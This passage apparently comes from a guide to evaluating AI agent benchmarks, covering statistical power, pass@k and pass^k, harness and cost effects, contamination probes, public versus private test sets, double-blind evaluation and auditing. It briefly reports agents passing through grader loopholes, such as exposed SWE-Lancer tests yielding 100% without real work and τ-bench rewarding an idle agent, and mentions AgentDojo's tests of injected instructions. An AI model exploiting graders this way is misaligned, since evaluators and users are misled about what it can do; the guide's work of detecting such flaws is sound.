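Before paying for trials, the builders can estimate the smallest difference they are likely to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% threshold, Miller's formula is

δ = 2.8 × √((V_diff + V_A/K + V_B/K) / n)

V_diff measures how much the agents' true difference varies from task to task, and V_A and V_B are their variances between trials. If both agents' chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100% and have a correlation of 0.5, V_diff is 1/12 + 1/12 − 2 × 1/24 = 1/12. With 120 tasks, the builders could detect a difference of 16.5 points from one trial per task and 9.9 points from five. No number of trials would get them below 7.4 points. Detecting 3 points would take at least 727 tasks. (Miller gives 969 for this case, having put V_diff at 1/9, but the assumptions in the paper lead to 1/12.)

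Bjarnason and colleagues report more encouraging numbers. With the variation typical of their data, nine runs per agent are enough to detect a difference of 2 points on SWE-bench Verified, and 36 are enough to detect 1 point. Their calculation treats the 500 tasks as fixed, so nine runs could show that a new prompt helps on these tasks, but not whether it would help on others.

### Success at least once and success every time

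Repeated trials also allow two other scores. *pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k trials succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. If an agent succeeds in c of m trials on a task, the estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The benchmark's score is the average over all tasks.

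Suppose the agent reschedules the budget review correctly in 7 of 10 trials. There are 120 ways to choose three of these trials. Only one choice consists of the three failures, so pass@3 is 1 − 1/120 = 99%. In 35 choices all three trials are successes, so pass^3 is 35/120 = 29%. Cubing the observed 70% gives 34%, but this method overestimates pass^3 on average.

pass@k answers whether an agent can do a task if someone can check several attempts and keep a good one. This suits a programmer who can run tests on five proposed repairs. pass^k answers whether people can rely on the agent without checking. It suits the budget review better, because three people may already have received the wrong time before anyone notices the mistake.

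The gap between pass@k and pass^k can be large. With the harness used in its training, DeepSWE-preview averaged 34.4% per trial on SWE-bench Verified, but its pass@5 was 52.9% and its pass^5 was 15.5%. The average success rate alone doesn't determine either number. An agent that always completes the same 70% of tasks has a pass@3 and a pass^3 of 70%, while an agent with a 70% chance on every task has a pass@3 of 97% and a pass^3 of 34%.

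Grading errors distort both pass@k and pass^k more as k grows. If a grader wrongly passes 5% of failed trials at random, an agent that can't do a task still has a 40% chance of at least one pass in ten trials (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If it wrongly fails 10% of successful trials at random, an agent that always succeeds gets a pass^3 of only 73% (0.9³). A large k therefore requires a very accurate grader.

### Reliability beyond repeated success

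An agent can also be unreliable in ways that repeating the same task won't reveal. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures in four groups:

| Group | What they did | What they measured |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran every task five times | Whether results, actions and resource use repeat |
| Robustness | Made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and reworded each request five ways | How much accuracy falls |
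| Predictability | Asked the agent afterwards how confident it was | Whether its confidence matches its success |
| Safety | Had a model judge look for broken rules | How often violations occur and how serious they are |

The study tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 GAIA tasks and the 26 τ-bench airline tasks with no known errors. The temperature was set to 0 where the model allowed it.

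Outcome consistency, for example, is the average over all tasks of

(2p̂ − 1)²

where p̂ is the share of successful runs. A task counts as 1 if the agent succeeds in all five runs or in none, 0.36 if it succeeds in four and 0.04 if it succeeds in three. An agent that always fails therefore gets a perfect score, so the measure means little without the accuracy. It also depends on the number of runs. An agent that succeeds half the time at random would average 0.2 with five runs and 0.1 with ten, so results are comparable only when the number of runs is the same.

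Overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled tool failures well, but many did worse when the same request was reworded. Newer models' stated confidence matched their success rates more closely, but on GAIA they were no better at telling their successful attempts from their failures.

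Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can approach a task in more ways and so vary more. Another possible reason is that weak models fail the same tasks every time, which the formula counts as consistent.

The overall figure is the equally weighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, though Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that other choices are possible. They keep safety separate so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare but serious violation. They also used only one agent harness per benchmark, and another could give different results. The individual measures are therefore more useful than the total. With little extra work, the office builders can measure outcome consistency from their five trials and robustness to wording from a second version of each request.

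### How the agent harness and the time limit change scores

In the Terminal-Bench 2.1 audit mentioned earlier, changing the harness lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, *Benchmarks as Software*, 2026). At the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points lower with Terminus-2, the benchmark's common harness, than with OpenAI's own Codex, and GPT-5.4 mini scored about 30 points lower.

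When the agents had up to 32 times as much time, the gap closed for GPT-5.4 and shrank to 5 points for GPT-5.4 mini, so most of the difference was due to speed. Across the benchmark, more than half of the failed trials had run out of time. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code, though each harness ran different models.

Such a gap should count if the claim includes speed, but not if the claim is about what an agent can do regardless of speed. Builders can run a few agents at several time limits and publish the curve. In Buchanan and colleagues' tests, few trials still ran out of time at the longest limit, except those of the small Qwen models. Most of the other models' remaining failures therefore had another cause.

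The size of the harness effect varies from model to model. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of the tasks with one harness and 34.9% with the other. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tried two models with three harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal Bench Pro. They found that pass rates differed by only 0 to 8 points, but the number of tokens per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40. Because the effect varies so much, nobody can convert a score from one harness to another by adding a fixed number of points.

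*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) compares entries on the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard and finds that newer models generally score higher within the same harness. But the top entries usually differ in both model and harness. On Snorkel AI's copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra with Codex scores 87.4% and Claude Fable 5 with Claude Code scores 83.8%. Claude Fable 5 scores 80.5% with Terminus-2, so the difference between its two harnesses is 3.3 points, close to the 3.6-point gap between the two leaders.

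*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, recommends always grading models in the same way. It also recommends giving them identical prompts and settings when testing the effect of one change, but using conditions that suit each model when finding out what it can do. The builders of the office benchmark run every model in one common harness, and also in its developer's own harness if there is one, and report both scores.

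### Common infrastructure and the cost of a score

If every research group writes its own evaluation harness, differences between harnesses are hard to separate from differences between agents. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, built one harness for nine benchmarks in programming, web navigation, science and customer service. An agent connects to it through a single standard Python function. The harness runs trials in parallel on hundreds of virtual machines, which cuts evaluation time from weeks to hours, and it records every model call with its token count and price.

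"Holistic Agent Leaderboard" reports 21,730 trials of nine models, which cost about $40,000 in total, or $1.84 per trial. At that rate, five trials of each of the 120 office tasks would cost about $1,100 per agent. Costs varied widely between benchmarks. Averaged over the models, one run of a benchmark cost from $13 on ScienceAgentBench to more than $450 on Online Mind2Web. The paper omits Claude Opus 4.1 from Online Mind2Web because that run was expected to cost about $20,000.

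Reporting cost next to accuracy changed which agents looked best. On Online Mind2Web, Claude Sonnet 4 with one harness cost $1,577 and GPT-5 with another cost $171, although their accuracy differed by only two points. The most expensive model was on the *Pareto frontier* (the agents that offer the best accuracy for their price) in only one of the nine benchmarks. More reasoning left accuracy unchanged or lowered it in 21 of 36 comparisons.

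These models date from 2025, so the rankings are out of date, and prices change even faster. The price of OpenAI's o3 had already fallen 80% since its release. Reports should give token counts as well as dollars, so readers can calculate the cost at current prices. Running times from such large parallel runs are less useful, because agents spend part of the time waiting for overloaded servers.

A shared program makes test conditions more equal, but it can't control all of them. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replaced a model without changing its name, and that a reseller could supply versions with lower numerical precision. In three benchmarks, agents ran into an obstacle such as a crashing browser or a missing file in about 40% of failed tasks. One agent harness for τ-bench contained examples from the test, and the team discovered this only after paying for the runs. Grading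 faults also turned up in later checks of the airline tasks.

### What a result report should contain

The AAIMES Network asks for at least the purpose of an evaluation, its method, the system and settings, the limits and uncertainty of the results, and any conflicts of interest. For an agent benchmark, a report that meets this standard could look like this:

| Item | Office benchmark example |
|---|---|
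| Claim | How often the agent completes routine office requests |
| Benchmark | Version 1.0.0 and its digest; all 120 tasks |
| Agent | Exact model version, provider, harness version, prompts, temperature and reasoning setting |
| Conditions | 60 minutes per trial, token limit, 2 GB of memory guaranteed and 6 GB at most, no internet; dates of the runs |
| Trials | Five per task; nine crashed before the agent started, and the builders reran them |
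| Grading | Grader and judge versions, with their measured false-pass and false-fail rates |
| Score | 65%, standard error 3.2 points, 95% interval 59% to 71%, for requests of this kind in general |
| Repeated success | pass@5 89%, pass^5 36% |
| Breakdown | Score and interval for each category and difficulty level |
| Comparisons | Paired difference from each other agent, its interval and the number of comparisons |
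| Cost | Tokens and dollars per trial, with the date of the prices |
| Interests | Who paid for the runs, and any ties to the agent's developer |

The interval in this report doesn't account for grading errors, so readers need the two error rates to judge how far the 65% might be off.

Builders should write down a rule for crashed trials before the first run. Buchanan and colleagues left infrastructure errors, roughly 27% of the original trials, out of their analysis of failures. That is reasonable when a server failed before the agent could start, but harder to justify when the agent itself used up the memory, because leaving out such crashes would favour agents that waste memory. The office builders rerun a trial only if the fault occurred outside the agent's container, and they decide this without looking at the grade. A trial that reaches the time limit counts, and the grader checks whatever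 the agent has left behind. In Buchanan and colleagues' data, 11.8% of such trials passed.

The report should also list any tasks that were not run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks when it evaluated o3 and o4-mini, because of infrastructure problems. Each model could have failed or solved all 23 remaining tasks, so its score on the full set could lie anywhere in a range of 4.6 percentage points.

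A headline or leaderboard has no room for the whole table. The shortest summary that still lets a reader compare two results is a line such as "65% (95% interval 59% to 71%), 120 tasks, five trials each, version 1.0.0, common harness, 60-minute limit", with a link to the full table.

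## Deciding what to publish and what to withhold

The results table for the office benchmark lists a score of 65%. Outsiders can check that score only if they have some of the files behind it, and the builders can decide separately whether to publish each kind of file.

| Part | What outsiders can check with it | Risk of releasing it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Whether the requests are clear and fit the claim | Models meet the requests in training |
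| Environments | Whether an agent has what it needs | Developers can train agents in them; real data may expose people |
| Reference solutions | Whether the tasks are solvable and the graders accept correct work | Models learn the answers |
| Graders | Whether the verdicts follow from the final states | Developers learn the expected values and the loopholes |
| Evaluation harness | How the builders handled limits, retries and crashes | Very little |
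| Traces and final states | Individual verdicts, by regrading | A successful trace is a worked solution |
| Results for each task | The total, its error and paired comparisons | Very little if the tasks are open |

Publishing the evaluation harness and the results is an easy decision because they reveal few answers. Without the harness, outsiders have to guess how it counted steps or handled a crash. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), on the upkeep of a public collection of evaluations, lists incomplete documentation of methods and original code among the obstacles to reproducing results.

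Publishing reference solutions usually reveals more than publishing instructions. A model that has seen the budget-review request still has to find the meeting, move it and write to three people. But if the task is to name the supplier that made the lowest offer, a model that remembers the name can pass without opening the mailbox. Software repair tasks carry a similar risk, as the contamination of SWE-bench Verified showed.

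A developer can also use an environment and its grader for training, by letting an agent attempt the budget-review task thousands of times and reinforcing the attempts that pass. The agent may then do unusually well on the benchmark without having memorised any of it.

Traces are the most useful evidence for an outsider who doubts a verdict. UK AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a review of 6,390 transcripts that found refusals and faulty tool calls. Many of the institute's transcripts are dozens of pages long, so in October 2026 it released an open-source program that turns a transcript into an interactive report (UK AISI, *Transect*, 2026). Language models can help label the passages, and reviewers can check each label against the original text because the labels may be wrong.

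Every trace repeats the task's instruction and much of its data, so builders who keep a task private have to keep its traces private too. Builders should also search the traces of public tasks for passwords and access keys before releasing those traces.

Designers can publish a benchmark's graders and still hide them from the agent during a trial. Ye and colleagues released all of Claw-Eval, but their program gives the agent only what it needs for the task and brings in the grading material after the agent has stopped. A later model could still learn the published graders in training.

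### What open and private tasks each leave unchecked

Public tasks can leak in two ways. They may end up in a model's training data, which is *contamination* in the strict sense, or an agent may look them up during a trial. Benchmark builders can prevent lookups by blocking the agent's network access, but they can't control what model developers collect for training.

Private tasks resist both kinds of leak, but outsiders then have to trust the owner's claims that the tasks are solvable, the graders work, every agent faced the same test, and no developer saw the tasks early.

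Private tasks also become less private as they are used. When the builders of the office benchmark test a model through its developer's servers, each trial sends the instruction and parts of the mailboxes to the company they are testing. They can avoid this if they can download the model's weights and run it themselves. For other models, they have to rely on the developer's promise not to keep the data, and outsiders have no direct way to confirm that promise. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) say in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outside prompts confidential at Google.

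### How to detect contamination

The most direct way to check whether a model's training data contains the benchmark is to search the data for long runs of the benchmark's text. Usually only the model's developer can do this. The search also misses translations, paraphrases and forum posts that discuss a solution in other words.

Outsiders can probe a model for signs that it was trained on a benchmark. Benchmark builders often put a *marker string*, or canary, in every file. This is a long random code that should appear nowhere else. Suppose the code has 32 characters, each a digit or a letter from a to f, and a model without internet access can supply the last 16 from the first 16. A random guess would succeed once in 16¹⁶, or about 18 billion billion, attempts, so the model has almost certainly seen the code, though it may have seen it in an article about the benchmark and not in the task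 files.

A model's failure to complete the code shows much less. The model may have learned the tasks without memorising the code, someone may have copied the tasks and left the code out, or developers may have trained the model not to recite such strings.

Another probe compares the probability a model assigns to the tasks in their published order with the probability it assigns to them in each of 99 random orders. A model that has memorised the benchmark's file may assign the published order a higher probability. If the model has never seen the file, the published order has only a 1% chance of being the most probable of the 100. This probe needs access to the model's probabilities, which many developers don't provide, and it works only if the published order was arbitrary.

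A third approach looks for the effect on scores. The builders write new tasks of the same kind and compare. Suppose an agent completes 65% of the 120 public tasks and 55% of 120 new ones, with one trial each. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.65 × 0.35/120 + 0.55 × 0.45/120) = 6.3 points

so the 95% interval for the ten-point drop runs from −2 to 22 points, and chance could explain it. Even a clear drop could mean that the new tasks are harder. To test this, the builders can run an agent whose model finished training before the benchmark came out. If that agent drops by ten points as well, the new tasks are probably harder. If it scores the same on both sets, contamination is more likely.

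This comparison detects training in the environment, which a search for copied text would miss. It can't tell deliberate training from accidental exposure, but readers don't need that distinction to judge whether the score is too high.

Lookups during a trial are easier to detect than contamination in training, because a complete trace contains every page the agent opened. A positive result from a good probe is strong evidence of training contamination, but a negative result rules out very little. Bean and colleagues advise benchmark builders to prepare for contamination, and builders have good reason to do so before release because the tests can miss it.

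### Compromises between open and private

| Method | What it prevents | What gets past it | What outsiders must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public development set, private test set | Training on the scored tasks | Leaks through the trials; repeated submissions | The owner's tasks and graders |
| Marker string | Accidental training, if developers filter for it | Copies without the string | Developers' filters |
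| Encrypted answers | Web crawlers that collect plain text | Anyone who uses the password | That nobody trained on decrypted copies |
| New or dated tasks | Training on tasks that did not exist yet | Old problems in new words | The model's stated training dates |
| Access for auditors | Hidden faults in private tasks | Whatever the auditors miss | The auditors |
| Double-blind run | Each side seeing the other's secrets | Bad tasks and bad graders | The hardware and the evaluator |

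With a *public development set and a private test set*, developers can study examples and fix problems with their harness before the scored run. Benchmark designers should draw both sets at random from the same pool, so that a difference between the scores does not reflect a difference in the tasks.

The private set still leaks information if its owner reports every score. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of an agent, and each attempts 60 private tasks once. If the agent's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 100% across the tasks, luck alone puts the best of the 20 scores about ten points above their average. Owners can limit this effect by allowing few submissions or by requiring several trials per task.

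An owner can also prove later that the private tasks did not change. On release day, the owner adds a long random string to the archive of private tasks and publishes a digest of the archive. The random string prevents anyone from using the digest to check guesses about the contents. When the owner eventually publishes the archive, anyone can recompute the digest. A match shows that these are the tasks the owner had on release day, but not that the owner used them for every agent.

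Builders can publish the password to encrypted answers next to the archive, because the encryption is meant to keep the text from web scrapers that copy files without decrypting them. An agent with internet access could also find the password, so encryption doesn't replace network limits.

*Dated tasks* let a reader count only those written after a model finished training, but this leaves a small sample. If the office builders added ten tasks a month, a model that finished training three months ago would have only 30 usable tasks, and its score would be as uncertain as the score for a single category. Models with different training dates would also have different sets of usable tasks, which rules out a paired comparison over the full set.

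Auditors can examine private tasks without making them public. They can repeat the release tests and compare a sample of verdicts with the traces. Some proposals would also give them access to the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, for example, proposes an interface that shows evaluators useful signals from inside a model without revealing its weights. The secure hardware it relies on is ready for use, but nobody has yet built and tested the interface.

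### The double-blind pilot

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) calls the conflict between model developers and evaluators a mutual privacy problem. The developer wants to protect its model weights, which are expensive to produce, and the evaluator wants to protect the test. In an ordinary evaluation, one of them has to share what it wants to protect.

Google DeepMind and four partners announced a pilot on August 27, 2026, in which neither side revealed its secret material to the other. It used an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer designed so that even the machine's operator can't read its contents. The enclave can issue cryptographic evidence of which program is running inside, so each party can check the program before handing over anything secret.

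OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a test of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which the evaluators could not see the weights and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. AVERI, an AI auditing organisation, used unreleased prompts from the industry consortium MLCommons, and the Singapore AI Safety Institute used its own. OpenMined's PySyft software managed how each party's code was submitted, approved and run.

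A 2024 trial by Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute used only public material (the old model GPT-2 and part of a biology dataset), so neither party had anything confidential to protect. The 2026 pilot is the first to protect a commercial model from the test's owner and a confidential test from the model's owner.

The enclaves ran on Google's own cloud, so the hardware and the cryptographic evidence must work as intended to protect the evaluators from Google. This is still better than relying on a promise, because the evaluators can check the evidence.

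The pilot also used sets of prompts. To run the budget-review task the same way, the builders would have to put the calendar, mail server and grader inside the protected system and stop the agent's tool calls from carrying information out. An agent that has to browse the live web would be even harder to isolate.

Double-blind runs prevent leaks between two parties, but even a perfect enclave would also hide any faults in the grader. The public still needs an auditor's report or a later release to judge the test itself.

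### What evaluators publish now

Most public scores come with too little information for others to rerun the evaluation. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 30 organisations, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked which details accompanied each score.

Of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had a score from only one party, such as the developer or an independent leaderboard, so measurements are rarely repeated. Scores that only the developer had reported were more common for agentic benchmarks (15.1%) than for safety benchmarks (0.8%).

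Where several parties reported scores, 7.2% of the pairs had scores that differed by more than a 5% threshold. When different organisations reported the same metric, the difference exceeded the threshold in 94 of 181 cases (51.9%). Not every such difference is an error, because the threshold ignores chance. On a 120-task benchmark, with success rates spread evenly as before, two single runs of the same agent would differ by more than five points about a third of the time.

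Reuel and colleagues also looked for the settings needed to repeat a run, and at least one was missing for 96.5% of the scores. The maximum output length was missing for 95.6% and the temperature for 93.9%. For agentic benchmarks, the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent were always missing. For the 180 pairs that both the developer and an outsider had scored, developers supplied none of the basic settings and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them.

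These percentages describe only what reached the collection. A leaderboard's table may omit a setting that a developer mentioned in the appendix of a PDF. The EvalEval Coalition's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure* later counted 134,652 scores, of which 78% lacked at least one applicable setting. The drop from 96.5% could reflect better reporting, new sources or a change in what counts as applicable.

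Companies that rank models also mix open and private tests. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* describes an index of nine evaluations. The company's AA-Briefcase, a test of long business tasks, is private, and the page lists a separate dataset, AA-Briefcase-Lite, beside it. The table in Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* marks which tests are private and gives each test's weight. Readers can therefore calculate what share of the index they have to take on trust, and every combined index should make this possible.

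### A shared format for results

The EvalEval Coalition, a group of researchers from many institutions, also produced Evaluation Cards. On September 22, 2026, the coalition and the UK AI Security Institute presented joint work on this problem in *How UK AISI and EvalEval Are Making Benchmark Results Reproducible* (Ghosh, 2026).

The coalition's format for results is *Every Eval Ever* (2026), a schema with a public repository. Each result is a record in JSON, a text format that programs can read. IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation* explains that each record includes who produced the result and how, which model they tested, and whether they used a hosted service or ran the model themselves. It can hold a total score and the results on individual tasks. Converters exist for several evaluation frameworks, including Inspect, so evaluators with Inspect logs don't have to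 copy settings by hand.

With a complete record, a reader can see whether two scores were produced with the same settings. If the record includes individual results, the reader can also recompute the total score and compare two agents task by task. Regrading and rerunning still require the files themselves. A shared format makes missing settings easy to notice, but evaluators have to fill them in.

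### The dispute over open and private tests

The best evidence for openness is the faults that outsiders have found. Because Zhu and colleagues could read the tasks and run the graders, they could show that τ-bench rewarded an agent that did nothing and that KernelBench accepted incorrect programs. The scores alone would have looked normal. Ghosh notes more generally that private methods, code and data are harder for others to scrutinise or build on.

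Auditors could have found the same faults in a private test under a confidentiality agreement, but the test's owner chooses the auditors and may choose few. Anyone who doubts an open benchmark can inspect it. Researchers found some of the faults in earlier sections only by looking for a particular trick that the builders had not imagined.

The case for secrecy is that an open benchmark may be accurate for the first agents tested on it but become misleading as later models train on it. Supporters of openness concede much of this. Hugging Face's *Community Evals*, which introduces a system for sharing scores, says that closed evaluations with published results are still crucial and that open reporting won't stop people from training models on test sets.

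There is a separate reason to keep dangerous tasks secret. A working solution to a task about attacking a power company would help attackers even if no model ever trained on it. Isaac and colleagues therefore consider double-blind runs most important for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity. This reason doesn't apply to harmless tasks, such as moving a budget review.

People also disagree about who should hold the private test. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that AI companies report internal evaluations that nobody else can use, and argues that third-party auditors should run the evaluations, as they do in other high-stakes industries. An outside owner has less reason to favour one developer, but it can also write a faulty grader, so someone else still needs to check its work.

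For these reasons, an open main set with a smaller private set suits most benchmarks. Outsiders can find faults in the open tasks, and comparing scores on the two sets shows whether the open score has become inflated. A fully private benchmark makes more sense when the content is dangerous or when an agent can pass by remembering a short answer.

### A release plan for the office benchmark

The office builders publish 120 tasks so that outsiders can rerun the whole benchmark. To detect contamination, they also keep a private set. Before release, they write five extra ordinary tasks for each of the 12 cells, which gives each cell 13 ordinary tasks and one pair of tasks in which the agent should decline one request. They keep the pairs public and draw five of the 13 ordinary tasks at random for the private set. Each cell then has ten public tasks, and the private set has 60.

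| Part | 120 public tasks | 60 private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and environments | Public, with a marker string in each file | Auditors only |
| Graders | Public; short expected answers encrypted | Auditors only |
| Reference solutions | Public, encrypted | Auditors only |
| Evaluation harness | Public | The same program |
| Traces and final states | Public, encrypted, after a search for passwords | Auditors only |
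| Results | Every trial | Total and standard error |

The mailboxes contain only invented messages, so publishing them exposes nobody. Harbor does not require a solution folder, so the public package runs without one. The evaluation harness decrypts the expected answers only in the separate grading container.

Two outside auditors receive the private set and repeat the release tests. They also check a random 30 of the 60 tasks by hand. If they find no faults in those 30, they can be 95% confident that at most four of the 60 are faulty. The auditors publish their names, their method, any ties to AI companies and the number of tasks they checked.

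Each agent gets five trials on every public and private task. The builders then compare its score on the 60 private tasks with its score on the 96 ordinary public ones, leaving out the pairs. If success rates vary evenly across tasks, as in the earlier calculations, the standard error of the difference is

√(0.117/60 + 0.117/96) = 5.6 points

where 0.117 is the variance of one task's average over five trials. The private set can therefore expose a gap of about 11 points or more. If an agent scores 84% on the ordinary public tasks and 66% on the private ones, the builders report both figures and warn that the public score is probably inflated. To expose a gap of five points, the builders would need about five times as many tasks in both sets. Adding private tasks alone would not be enough, because the 96 public tasks by themselves contribute a standard error of 3.5 points.

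For each score, the builders publish the results report described earlier. Following the EvalEval Coalition's checklist, they add the random seeds and a link to the harness's code, and they keep the report as a dated document at a permanent address. They also submit the result to Every Eval Ever so that it is available outside their own website.

Testing a model that runs on its developer's servers exposes the private tasks to the developer. The builders ask each developer to promise in writing not to store the tasks, allow each one two scored runs a year, and assume the tasks will leak eventually. After a year they publish the private set, with its traces and solutions, and replace it with 60 new tasks. Anyone can then check the old set against the digest from release day and regrade the traces to verify the private scores.

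## Auditing a published benchmark, then correcting or retiring it

A company is choosing between two office assistants, which scored 65% and 60% on the office benchmark. Before it pays more for the higher-scoring agent, it needs to know whether a fault in the benchmark could explain the gap. An outsider can check for such faults in four ways, the first two of which need only the paper and the public files.

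| Check | What the outsider needs | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Paper, tasks and graders | Known kinds of design flaw | Faults in how a leaderboard ran the benchmark |
| Disclosure | Paper and code repository | Missing versions, settings and costs | Whether the test was any good |
| Regrading | Saved traces and final states | Ungraded trials and wrong totals | Bad tasks and bad grading rules |
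| Task review | Tasks, tests, traces and subject experts | Impossible tasks and wrong verdicts | Faults in tasks that nobody reviewed |

### Applying the Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Much of the advice from Zhu and colleagues in earlier sections comes from their Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has three parts. Ten items on task validity cover the tools, environment and set-up, including whether the agent can reach the answers. Twenty items on outcome validity cover the graders. Thirteen items on reporting include open data, statistical significance and evidence about known flaws.

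An item earns 1 point if the benchmark satisfies it and 0 if not, and the score for each part is the average over the items that apply. A benchmark that uses only state comparison and a model judge has five applicable outcome items, so it scores 0.8 if it misses one, the same as a benchmark that misses four when all twenty apply.

These averages don't reflect how serious a fault is. SWE-Lancer's exposed tests count as a single failed item, although they let an agent score 100% without completing any job. An outsider should therefore read the failed items rather than compare benchmarks by their averages.

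Zhu and colleagues assessed ten agent benchmarks and found task flaws in seven, outcome flaws in seven, and reporting gaps in all ten. They chose the ten open benchmarks from 17 that major AI companies had used between January 2024 and March 2025 or that had won awards. The results therefore describe prominent public benchmarks of that period. Several of these benchmarks now have corrected versions, so an outsider has to check which version produced a score.

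A failed item helps an auditor locate a problem, but not measure how far the score is off. Zhu and colleagues ran experiments to measure the effect of the flaws they found, and an outsider can repeat the ones that need few resources, such as running an agent that does nothing. Even a low error rate can change the rankings when agents' scores are close. On SWE-bench Verified, incorrect repairs passed on 5.2% of tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions wrong.

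An outsider should also test the tools, because an agent plans its actions from the tools' descriptions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) examined the tools in four benchmarks. In AgentDojo, which tests whether agents resist instructions hidden in the data they read, at least 5 of the 25 tools that change data did not behave as described. The study's automatic checker misses many faults, so a tool that passes may still be wrong. The study recommends that graders check the stored data rather than the tool's success message. In the office benchmark, an email tool might report "sent" even though the mail server dropped the message.

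Language models can do some of the reading that an audit requires. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) tested them as auditors on 50 tasks from BIXBench, a benchmark of biological data analysis. Gemini 3.0 Flash found 45.8% of the known faults from the task definitions alone and 66.7% when it also had summaries of agents' attempts. Some other models did no better with the summaries, or slightly worse. A model's list of faults is a useful start, but a short list is weak evidence that the benchmark is sound.

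### Checking what the paper discloses

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* with two reports that gave the same model SWE-bench Verified scores about ten points apart. They spent an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's repository but still couldn't tell which score to cite. The reports had used different agent harnesses, and the official harness had changed in the meantime.

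They then scored the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks and four older benchmarks without agents, such as MMLU. Each field received 1 for full disclosure, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none:

| Field | Examples of what it covers | Agent papers | Older papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark identity | Version, subset, grader version | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Agent harness | Version, tools, step limit, container digest | 0.44 | Not applicable |
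| Model settings | Sampling method, attempts per task, date | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | Tokens, dollars or running time | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Failures | Counts by type of failure and task | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | | 0.38 | 0.66 |

None of the agent papers gave the cost of running the agents, and none identified its container image by digest, though several gave a changeable tag. AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, partly because it counted five kinds of outcome in each environment. SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, both at 0.20.

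The agent papers average lower than the older papers because of fields other than harness, especially benchmark identity and cost. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the harness field, which the older papers don't need, pulls the agent average down. But in their own figures the harness mean is 0.44 and the overall agent mean is 0.38, so leaving the field out would lower the agent average to 0.36.

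One auditor did all the scoring in a single pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi expect that a second auditor might change two or three entries. Lowering three entries for the older papers by half a point each would reduce their average to 0.56, still well above 0.38. The choice of papers is a bigger limitation, because twelve well-known papers are not a random sample. The auditor also scored two of the agent papers, on OSWorld and MLE-bench, from their abstracts and repository front pages because the full text would not load.

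An outsider can apply the same five fields to the report that contains the score in question. This is more useful than applying them to the original paper, since a 2023 paper can't describe a harness used in 2026. A score may still be correct if the report leaves out a field. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements. A report can also describe every setting of a benchmark that passes an agent that does nothing, so full disclosure doesn't show that the score is right.

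### Regrading the published traces

Saved traces let an outsider check whether the leaderboard applied the benchmark's own rules. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) did this without running an agent or calling a model. The paper checked two public leaderboards, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) of Kapoor and colleagues and the τ²-bench leaderboard.

HAL ran nine models on τ-bench's airline tasks with both Tool-Calling, an agent harness written for the benchmark, and Generalist, a general-purpose harness. On the 41 tasks whose reference solution reads or changes the database, Generalist scored 13 points lower than Tool-Calling. A reader could easily conclude that a general-purpose harness is much worse at these tasks.

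τ-bench runs its grader only when a conversation formally ends. This happens when the agent transfers the customer to a human or when the simulated customer replies with a stop signal. The Generalist usually sent a closing message and exited, and the customer often never gave the signal. The grader then didn't run, and HAL stored the trial as a failure. It had graded 98% of the Tool-Calling trials but only 51% of the Generalist's.

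Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the original environment and applied τ-bench's grading rule to the ungraded trials. The Generalist's score rose from 30% to 43%, and the two harnesses tied.

The regrading shows that the published comparison was unfair, but the tie doesn't show that the harnesses are equally good. Most of the Generalist's gain came from tasks in which the reference solution only reads the database, and an idle agent can pass those. On tasks that require changing the database, its pass rate rose from 28% to 33%. That gain is more convincing because all 23 newly passed trials contained the required change. The Generalist still trailed for seven of the nine models, down from eight, although 40 to 82 trials per model are too few to settle the small gaps.

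Liu found three more faults:

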